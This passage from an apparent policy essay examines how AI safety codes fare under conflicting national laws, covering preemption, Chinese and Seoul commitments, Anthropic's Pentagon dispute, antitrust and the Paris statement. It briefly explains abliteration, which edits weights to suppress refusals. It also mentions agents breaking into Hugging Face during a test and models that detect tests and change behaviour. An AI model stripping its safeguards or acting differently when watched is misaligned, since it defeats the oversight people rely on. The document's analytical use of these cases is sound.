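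Supporters of a national rule say companies can't easily follow 50 different ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, said some states require services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data that could verify them. He added that small companies might withdraw from some states. These problems matter less for frontier safety, where California and New York have much the same rules and small companies are mostly exempt. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but let states act on fraud and children's safety. He opposed the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

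The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January, and Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act as a federal minimum that states could add to, so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are stronger. A state might require incident reports sooner than the federal law does but impose smaller penalties, and a developer that preferred the federal rule could argue in court that the state's law was weaker overall.

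## One code under conflicting national laws

Congress can settle a conflict between a state's AI law and a federal one, but no legislature can do the same for the laws of the United States, China and the European Union. A developer that operates in all three has to work out for itself what its code requires when their laws conflict.

### Three senses of "universal"

A code can be universal because its text is the same everywhere, because it binds every firm that matters, or because a breach has the same consequence wherever it happens. The code on marketing breast-milk substitutes has one text and addresses every formula maker, but companies can legally give out free samples in some countries and not in others.

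Most AI codes have a single text, but companies' commitments under them can still differ. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, so the limits vary. xAI signed only one chapter of the EU code. Even the Paris statement of November 2026 exists in two versions. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification" to the list. One version may just be an earlier draft, but verification is usually the hardest part of such an agreement.

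No AI code binds every relevant firm. The White House Accord has six signatories, all American. The Seoul commitments have a much wider membership, but DeepSeek and Alibaba never joined.

How much universal adoption matters depends on the norm. If one company promises never to sell its users' medical conversations, its users benefit even if no rival follows. But one company's promise not to help anyone make a pathogen offers little protection if an attacker can use a rival's capable model.

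The codes are weakest on the consequences for breaking them. Only the EU code is backed by a regulator that can impose large fines, and those fines cover models on the European market. A company that breaks the same advertised promise in several countries could face a very large fine in Britain and a small one in China. Penalties can differ between countries and still work, as long as each exceeds what the company gains from the breach.

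### The Chinese commitments and the Seoul text

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, which published the Chinese commitments in December 2024, is only partly an industry body. Several government departments guided its creation in 2017, and a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs its secretariat. The 17 original signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. Of these six, only Zhipu had also signed in Seoul. 01.AI and MiniMax joined the Seoul commitments later.

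In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found considerable overlap between the two texts. The table compares their main clauses.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life | Set up a safety team and a system for managing risks |
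| Testing | Test models internally and externally | Test models before release, including by simulated attack |
| Thresholds | Define the level at which a risk is intolerable | None |
| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds | None |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Protect data, software and hardware |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework and explain the role of outsiders | Disclose a model's abilities and limits, and the company's safety practices |
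| Research | Study the risks AI poses to society | Study the safety of new systems, such as AI agents and robots |
| Deadline | The next summit, for the framework | None |

The Chinese text contains most of the ordinary good practice in the Seoul text but not the promise to stop if risks pass a set threshold. A Chinese signatory can therefore test a model, find that it would help a novice make a pathogen, disclose this and release the model without breaking its commitment. In July 2025 the alliance presented a revised version in Shanghai that added international cooperation and precautions against the dangers of the most advanced models. The two texts now cover more of the same subjects, but the Chinese one still sets only a general duty to take precautions, with no threshold for stopping.

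Some Chinese researchers have gone further. Also in July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The framework is a proposal, so it does not bind the companies that signed the alliance's text.

The state also has a different role in the two arrangements. The British and South Korean governments persuaded companies to sign in Seoul, but neither could block an American model. Since 2023, companies in China have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public, so Chinese developers are under official control before release regardless of what they have promised.

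That control is a weak substitute for the missing clauses, because the assessment has concentrated on what a model tells the public, including politically forbidden content. In addition, the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a clause that uses it can refer to protecting people from a dangerous model or protecting the state from content that embarrasses it. A company in Beijing and a company in London could therefore sign matching translations with different duties in mind.

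### When a state orders what the code forbids

A firm's code conflicts with local law when the law requires something the code forbids. If the law merely permits it, the firm can easily follow the code by not doing it. 3M avoided this conflict in South Africa by promising to follow the Sullivan Principles only as far as the law allowed.

Yahoo faced such an order in 2004, when Chinese authorities demanded information about an email account. The account belonged to Shi Tao, a journalist who had told a foreign website how the government wanted newspapers to handle the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo's Chinese operation supplied the information, and a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison.

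In *International Business, Human Rights, and Moral Complicity*, Hoffman and McNulty (2009) argue that Yahoo did wrong by obeying Chinese law. They use the case to define the "complicity problem", which arises when a multinational directly or indirectly supports government policies that violate human rights, whether willingly or under pressure. But they accept that Yahoo was partly a victim, since refusing would have put its employees and its Chinese business at risk.

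Their definition is so broad that they apply it to manufacturers in China whose workers lack free speech and free association, and they say the criticism of Yahoo could extend to virtually every international company there. A manager can't use a definition that broad to decide which orders to refuse. A code needs a narrower test, such as whether the firm's own act is the means of the abuse. Under that test, a firm could pay tax to a government but could not give its police a dissident's name.

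Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, thought the company could either enter China and follow its law or stay out. Senator Christopher Dodd saw the same two options and told Google's employees in 2007 that the company should stop censoring its search results even if China then shut the service down. Hoffman and McNulty reject both answers because China's policy would survive either way. In 2010 Google stopped censoring and redirected its Chinese users to its Hong Kong site, and China's censorship continued without Google's participation. That is enough if the ban on censoring is a side constraint in Nozick's sense, a limit on Google's own actions whatever the outcome, but not if the ban is a means of changing China.

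The Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded with campaign groups, investors and academics in 2008, tries to give companies more choices in how they respond to government orders. Under its guidelines, a member should ask for a written order that names the official and the legal basis, read the order as narrowly as possible, and keep a record of it. If an order appears unlawful or too broad, the member should ask the government to clarify or withdraw it, and may challenge it in court. Members can choose which orders to challenge based on factors such as how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to win.

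These rules might have slowed the handover of Shi's details, but a Chinese court would probably not have ruled for Yahoo. The more useful rule applies earlier, when a member decides whether to enter a market and where to store data, because a company can't be forced to hand over data it doesn't hold. Before expanding in Vietnam, Yahoo chose to run its Vietnamese service from Singapore, where Vietnamese police could not simply order local staff to open an account.

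Hoffman and McNulty called the initiative aspirational in 2009, when it was a few months old. Independent assessors now review how members handle government demands, although many of their findings are confidential. Secrecy laws also limit the initiative in democracies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, left in 2013 because member companies could not speak freely about US surveillance orders.

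An AI developer could adopt the same procedure for orders to reveal users' conversations. Orders to remove a safeguard or hand over model weights are harder, because the developer can't keep its main product out of every country. It could at least list in advance the few orders it would refuse even if refusing meant leaving a market. The UN Guiding Principles support such a list. Under them, companies should respect human rights as far as they can when local law conflicts with those rights, and should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as a legal duty.

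### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A developer's home state can also make such demands. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, and that the law had not yet adapted to AI's ability to assemble scattered, legally obtained data into a picture of anyone's life.

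The department replied that it had no interest in either use, but objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The label bars defence contractors from using the company's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic maintained that the label applied only to contractors' work for the department.

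In March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. It argued that the government was punishing it for its public views, had given it no fair hearing, and was misusing laws meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The government answered that it was free to choose its suppliers, and that a company able to alter its model might interfere with operations.

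A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the measures before her on 26 March, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. Tom's Hardware reported that the litigation was still unresolved in June.

Unlike Yahoo, Anthropic could keep its code without breaking the law, because no law ordered it to sell its models for these purposes. The government punished it by other means, which made the code harder to keep. Hegseth had also threatened to compel the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies. That threat is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic's products were a security risk.

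OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said that existing law, contract terms and technical safeguards would rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two companies announced similar limits, but a limit that refers to existing law may change if the law changes.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance is also narrower than a universal minimum. It protects Americans, and Amodei said he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The same surveillance could target someone in Germany or India without breaking Anthropic's rule.

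Governments may gain more of this leverage. In 2026 Trump asked developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models, and gave the agencies a role in choosing who else gets early access. The arrangement is voluntary. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use such powers against companies in conflict with it.

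### Competition law

A developer that can't afford to keep a promise alone may want its rivals to make the same one, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually rule that agreements between rivals to limit output are illegal without considering their benefits, and a joint six-month halt in training could look like such an agreement.

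A safety motive may not protect a shared code from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and said that argument should be made to Congress. Developers who defended a code by claiming that competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

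Developers have therefore sought an antitrust exemption. Supporters can point out that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination, and that a company's lawyers may block useful meetings because the law is uncertain. The US Defense Production Act is a partial model. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement under government supervision. The government used this defence for agreements on medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

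Others think developers don't need an antitrust exemption. Any company may pause on its own, and Congress can order all of them to. Courts are also more tolerant of shared safety tests, because they weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. This view is convincing for testing and sharing incident reports, but less so for a joint pause, because a single company has little reason to pause first and Congress may not act.

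A broad exemption from competition law could let developers agree not to do more than the minimum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A safer exemption would cover only named acts, such as a pause after a specified test result, require an official to be present, and expire on a set date. Even then, an American exemption would not protect developers from European or Chinese competition law.

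### Developers outside the codes

Even if every signatory paused, developers that haven't signed could continue. The problem is greatest when one of them publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and change it. The developer can't recall the copies, and fining it doesn't remove them.

Users can also remove the safeguards. In a technique called abliteration, they find the pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and edit the weights to suppress it. The model then answers many requests it was trained to refuse, and the editing takes far less computing power than training.

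A code for the other developers can still give people time to prepare defences. If the signatories withhold a dangerous hacking ability and an outsider publishes a model with the same ability nine months later, software makers will have had nine months to repair flaws. Such a delay helps a good deal with software but less with biological weapons, because a defence such as a vaccine may take much longer to make and distribute.

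Open weights also have benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's account, and users in poorer countries can run it without paying a foreign supplier. A code that banned all open release would therefore go beyond what different doctrines agree on. A code could more easily require the same tests before an open release as before any other, and have testers try to remove the safeguards, since somebody will do so after the release.

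### The Paris statement

In the Paris statement of 9 November 2026, developers "acknowledge" the risk of people removing safeguards, including through abliteration, but promise nothing specific about it. Under the statement, any response should also preserve the benefits of open-weight development.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Canadian text names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The statement was open to new signatories, which could explain the added states but not the missing company.

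The states with the most power over frontier developers are missing from the signatories of the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) notes that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union, which has the most developed rules.

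Developers who signed commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices", so a company that allows little outside testing now may not have to allow more.

The clause on shutting down models is stronger. Companies commit to mechanisms that can stop models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Such a mechanism could have helped contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. The words "within their control" exclude weights a company has already published.

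Governments also commit to provide confidential channels for employees who report serious dangers, and recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Governments, researchers and developers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public collection, which would make it much easier to compare companies.

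The statement is also far from a universal minimum because its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The duty is therefore only as strict as each authority's standards, and there is no duty where an authority has none. Stanciuc's article points out that the statement contains no shared limits on risk.

The French presidency called the statement the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which were also international and included an explicit promise to stop. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the new text was too weak. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't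 object to its content but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

### Washington, Beijing and the G20

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments would cover more of them than the Paris statement does. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise covered only the governments' own conduct. Rules for companies would require each government to trust the other to police its own firms, which it may regard as national assets.

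Talks resumed under Trump. After he met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. An incident channel can prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country's developers may build.

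10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Burnham's plan for a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact" that the G20 countries would agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027. It aims to ensure that people can control AI systems and step in when they go wrong, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and that AI benefits the public while staying out of the hands of bad actors. The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

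These aims are too general to enforce, although the British AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has said the world can't wait until the Manchester summit to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). His government nevertheless puts the international agreement ahead of a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). If the talks fail, Britain could have neither the agreement nor its own AI law by the end of 2027.

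The talks may well fail, because the plan needs American and Chinese approval. Citing Politico, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports that the US administration resists international regulation and that few people know what form the compact will take. One person familiar with the discussions suggested something like a "coalition of the willing". A coalition could start without the United States and China, but it would then resemble the Paris statement.

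Burnham is reportedly following the example of Gordon Brown, who led the G20's response to the financial crisis in 2009. The bank rules that followed are an encouraging precedent. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has no power to make law, but its members wrote most of its standards on bank capital into their own laws, and it publishes reviews of how closely they did so. However, governments had just spent huge sums rescuing banks and already had supervisors who could inspect them, while few have comparable supervisors for AI developers.

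### A treaty or national variety

Hoffman and McNulty want to go beyond voluntary codes to a declaration on the rights and duties of business that could lead to a binding treaty. They find three faults in existing codes: the principles are too general to guide a complex business, nobody certifies that firms follow them, and firms that violate them face no predictable consequences. A treaty could also protect a company that refuses an unjust order, because its competitors would have the same duty to refuse.

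Their main precedent is the ban on foreign bribery. American companies complained that the 1977 US ban put them at a disadvantage, and the US Commerce Department estimated that they lost about $11 billion in contracts between 1994 and 1997 because they obeyed it. The United States kept the law, and in 1997, 20 years after it passed, the OECD countries agreed on similar rules.

The bribery treaty is a better precedent for some AI practices than for others. Host states already prohibited bribery on paper, so the treaty did not require companies to break local law. A similar treaty would not have helped Yahoo, because a government that jails journalists is unlikely to join a treaty that lets companies refuse to identify them. But the bribery treaty also worked through the companies' home states, which could punish their own firms without the host states' consent. Frontier developers have few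 home states, so an AI treaty could cover most of them with a handful of members, but these would have to include the United States and China, which would be difficult to achieve.

Another argument for a treaty is that disclosure may stop being enough. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's weights does not solve this. Rost compares six forms of oversight and describes companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest in design. The six also include nuclear inspection under a treaty, where inspectors don't depend on a company's goodwill. Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the results as hypotheses.

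The first binding treaty on AI shows how little governments may agree to. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed. Each party to the treaty can apply its duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. No party has to apply it to national security, so it would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

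Supporters of differing national laws also have good arguments. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, Libnanews reports. Different laws let governments learn from one another's mistakes, whereas a mistake in a treaty applies everywhere and may take years to correct. Rost finds a similar advantage in the American states' separate rules on software that helps judges with sentencing, since no single failure can compromise the whole country. The drawback is that nobody monitors the tools across states.

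For many subjects that drawback is acceptable. If France and Japan disagree about how a chatbot should treat teenagers, a mistake in one country mostly harms people there. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, the country with the weakest rules can endanger all the others. The case for a treaty is therefore strongest for a few acts whose harm crosses borders, such as helping to make biological weapons or letting AI agents break into other people's systems. The treaty could forbid these acts and leave the tests to an expert body that updates them, as the Basel Committee does with its standards.

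A short treaty of this kind would leave out some of the hardest conflicts. Governments disagree openly about autonomous weapons, for example, so a developer that refuses to supply such weapons would still have to rely on its own code and its national courts.
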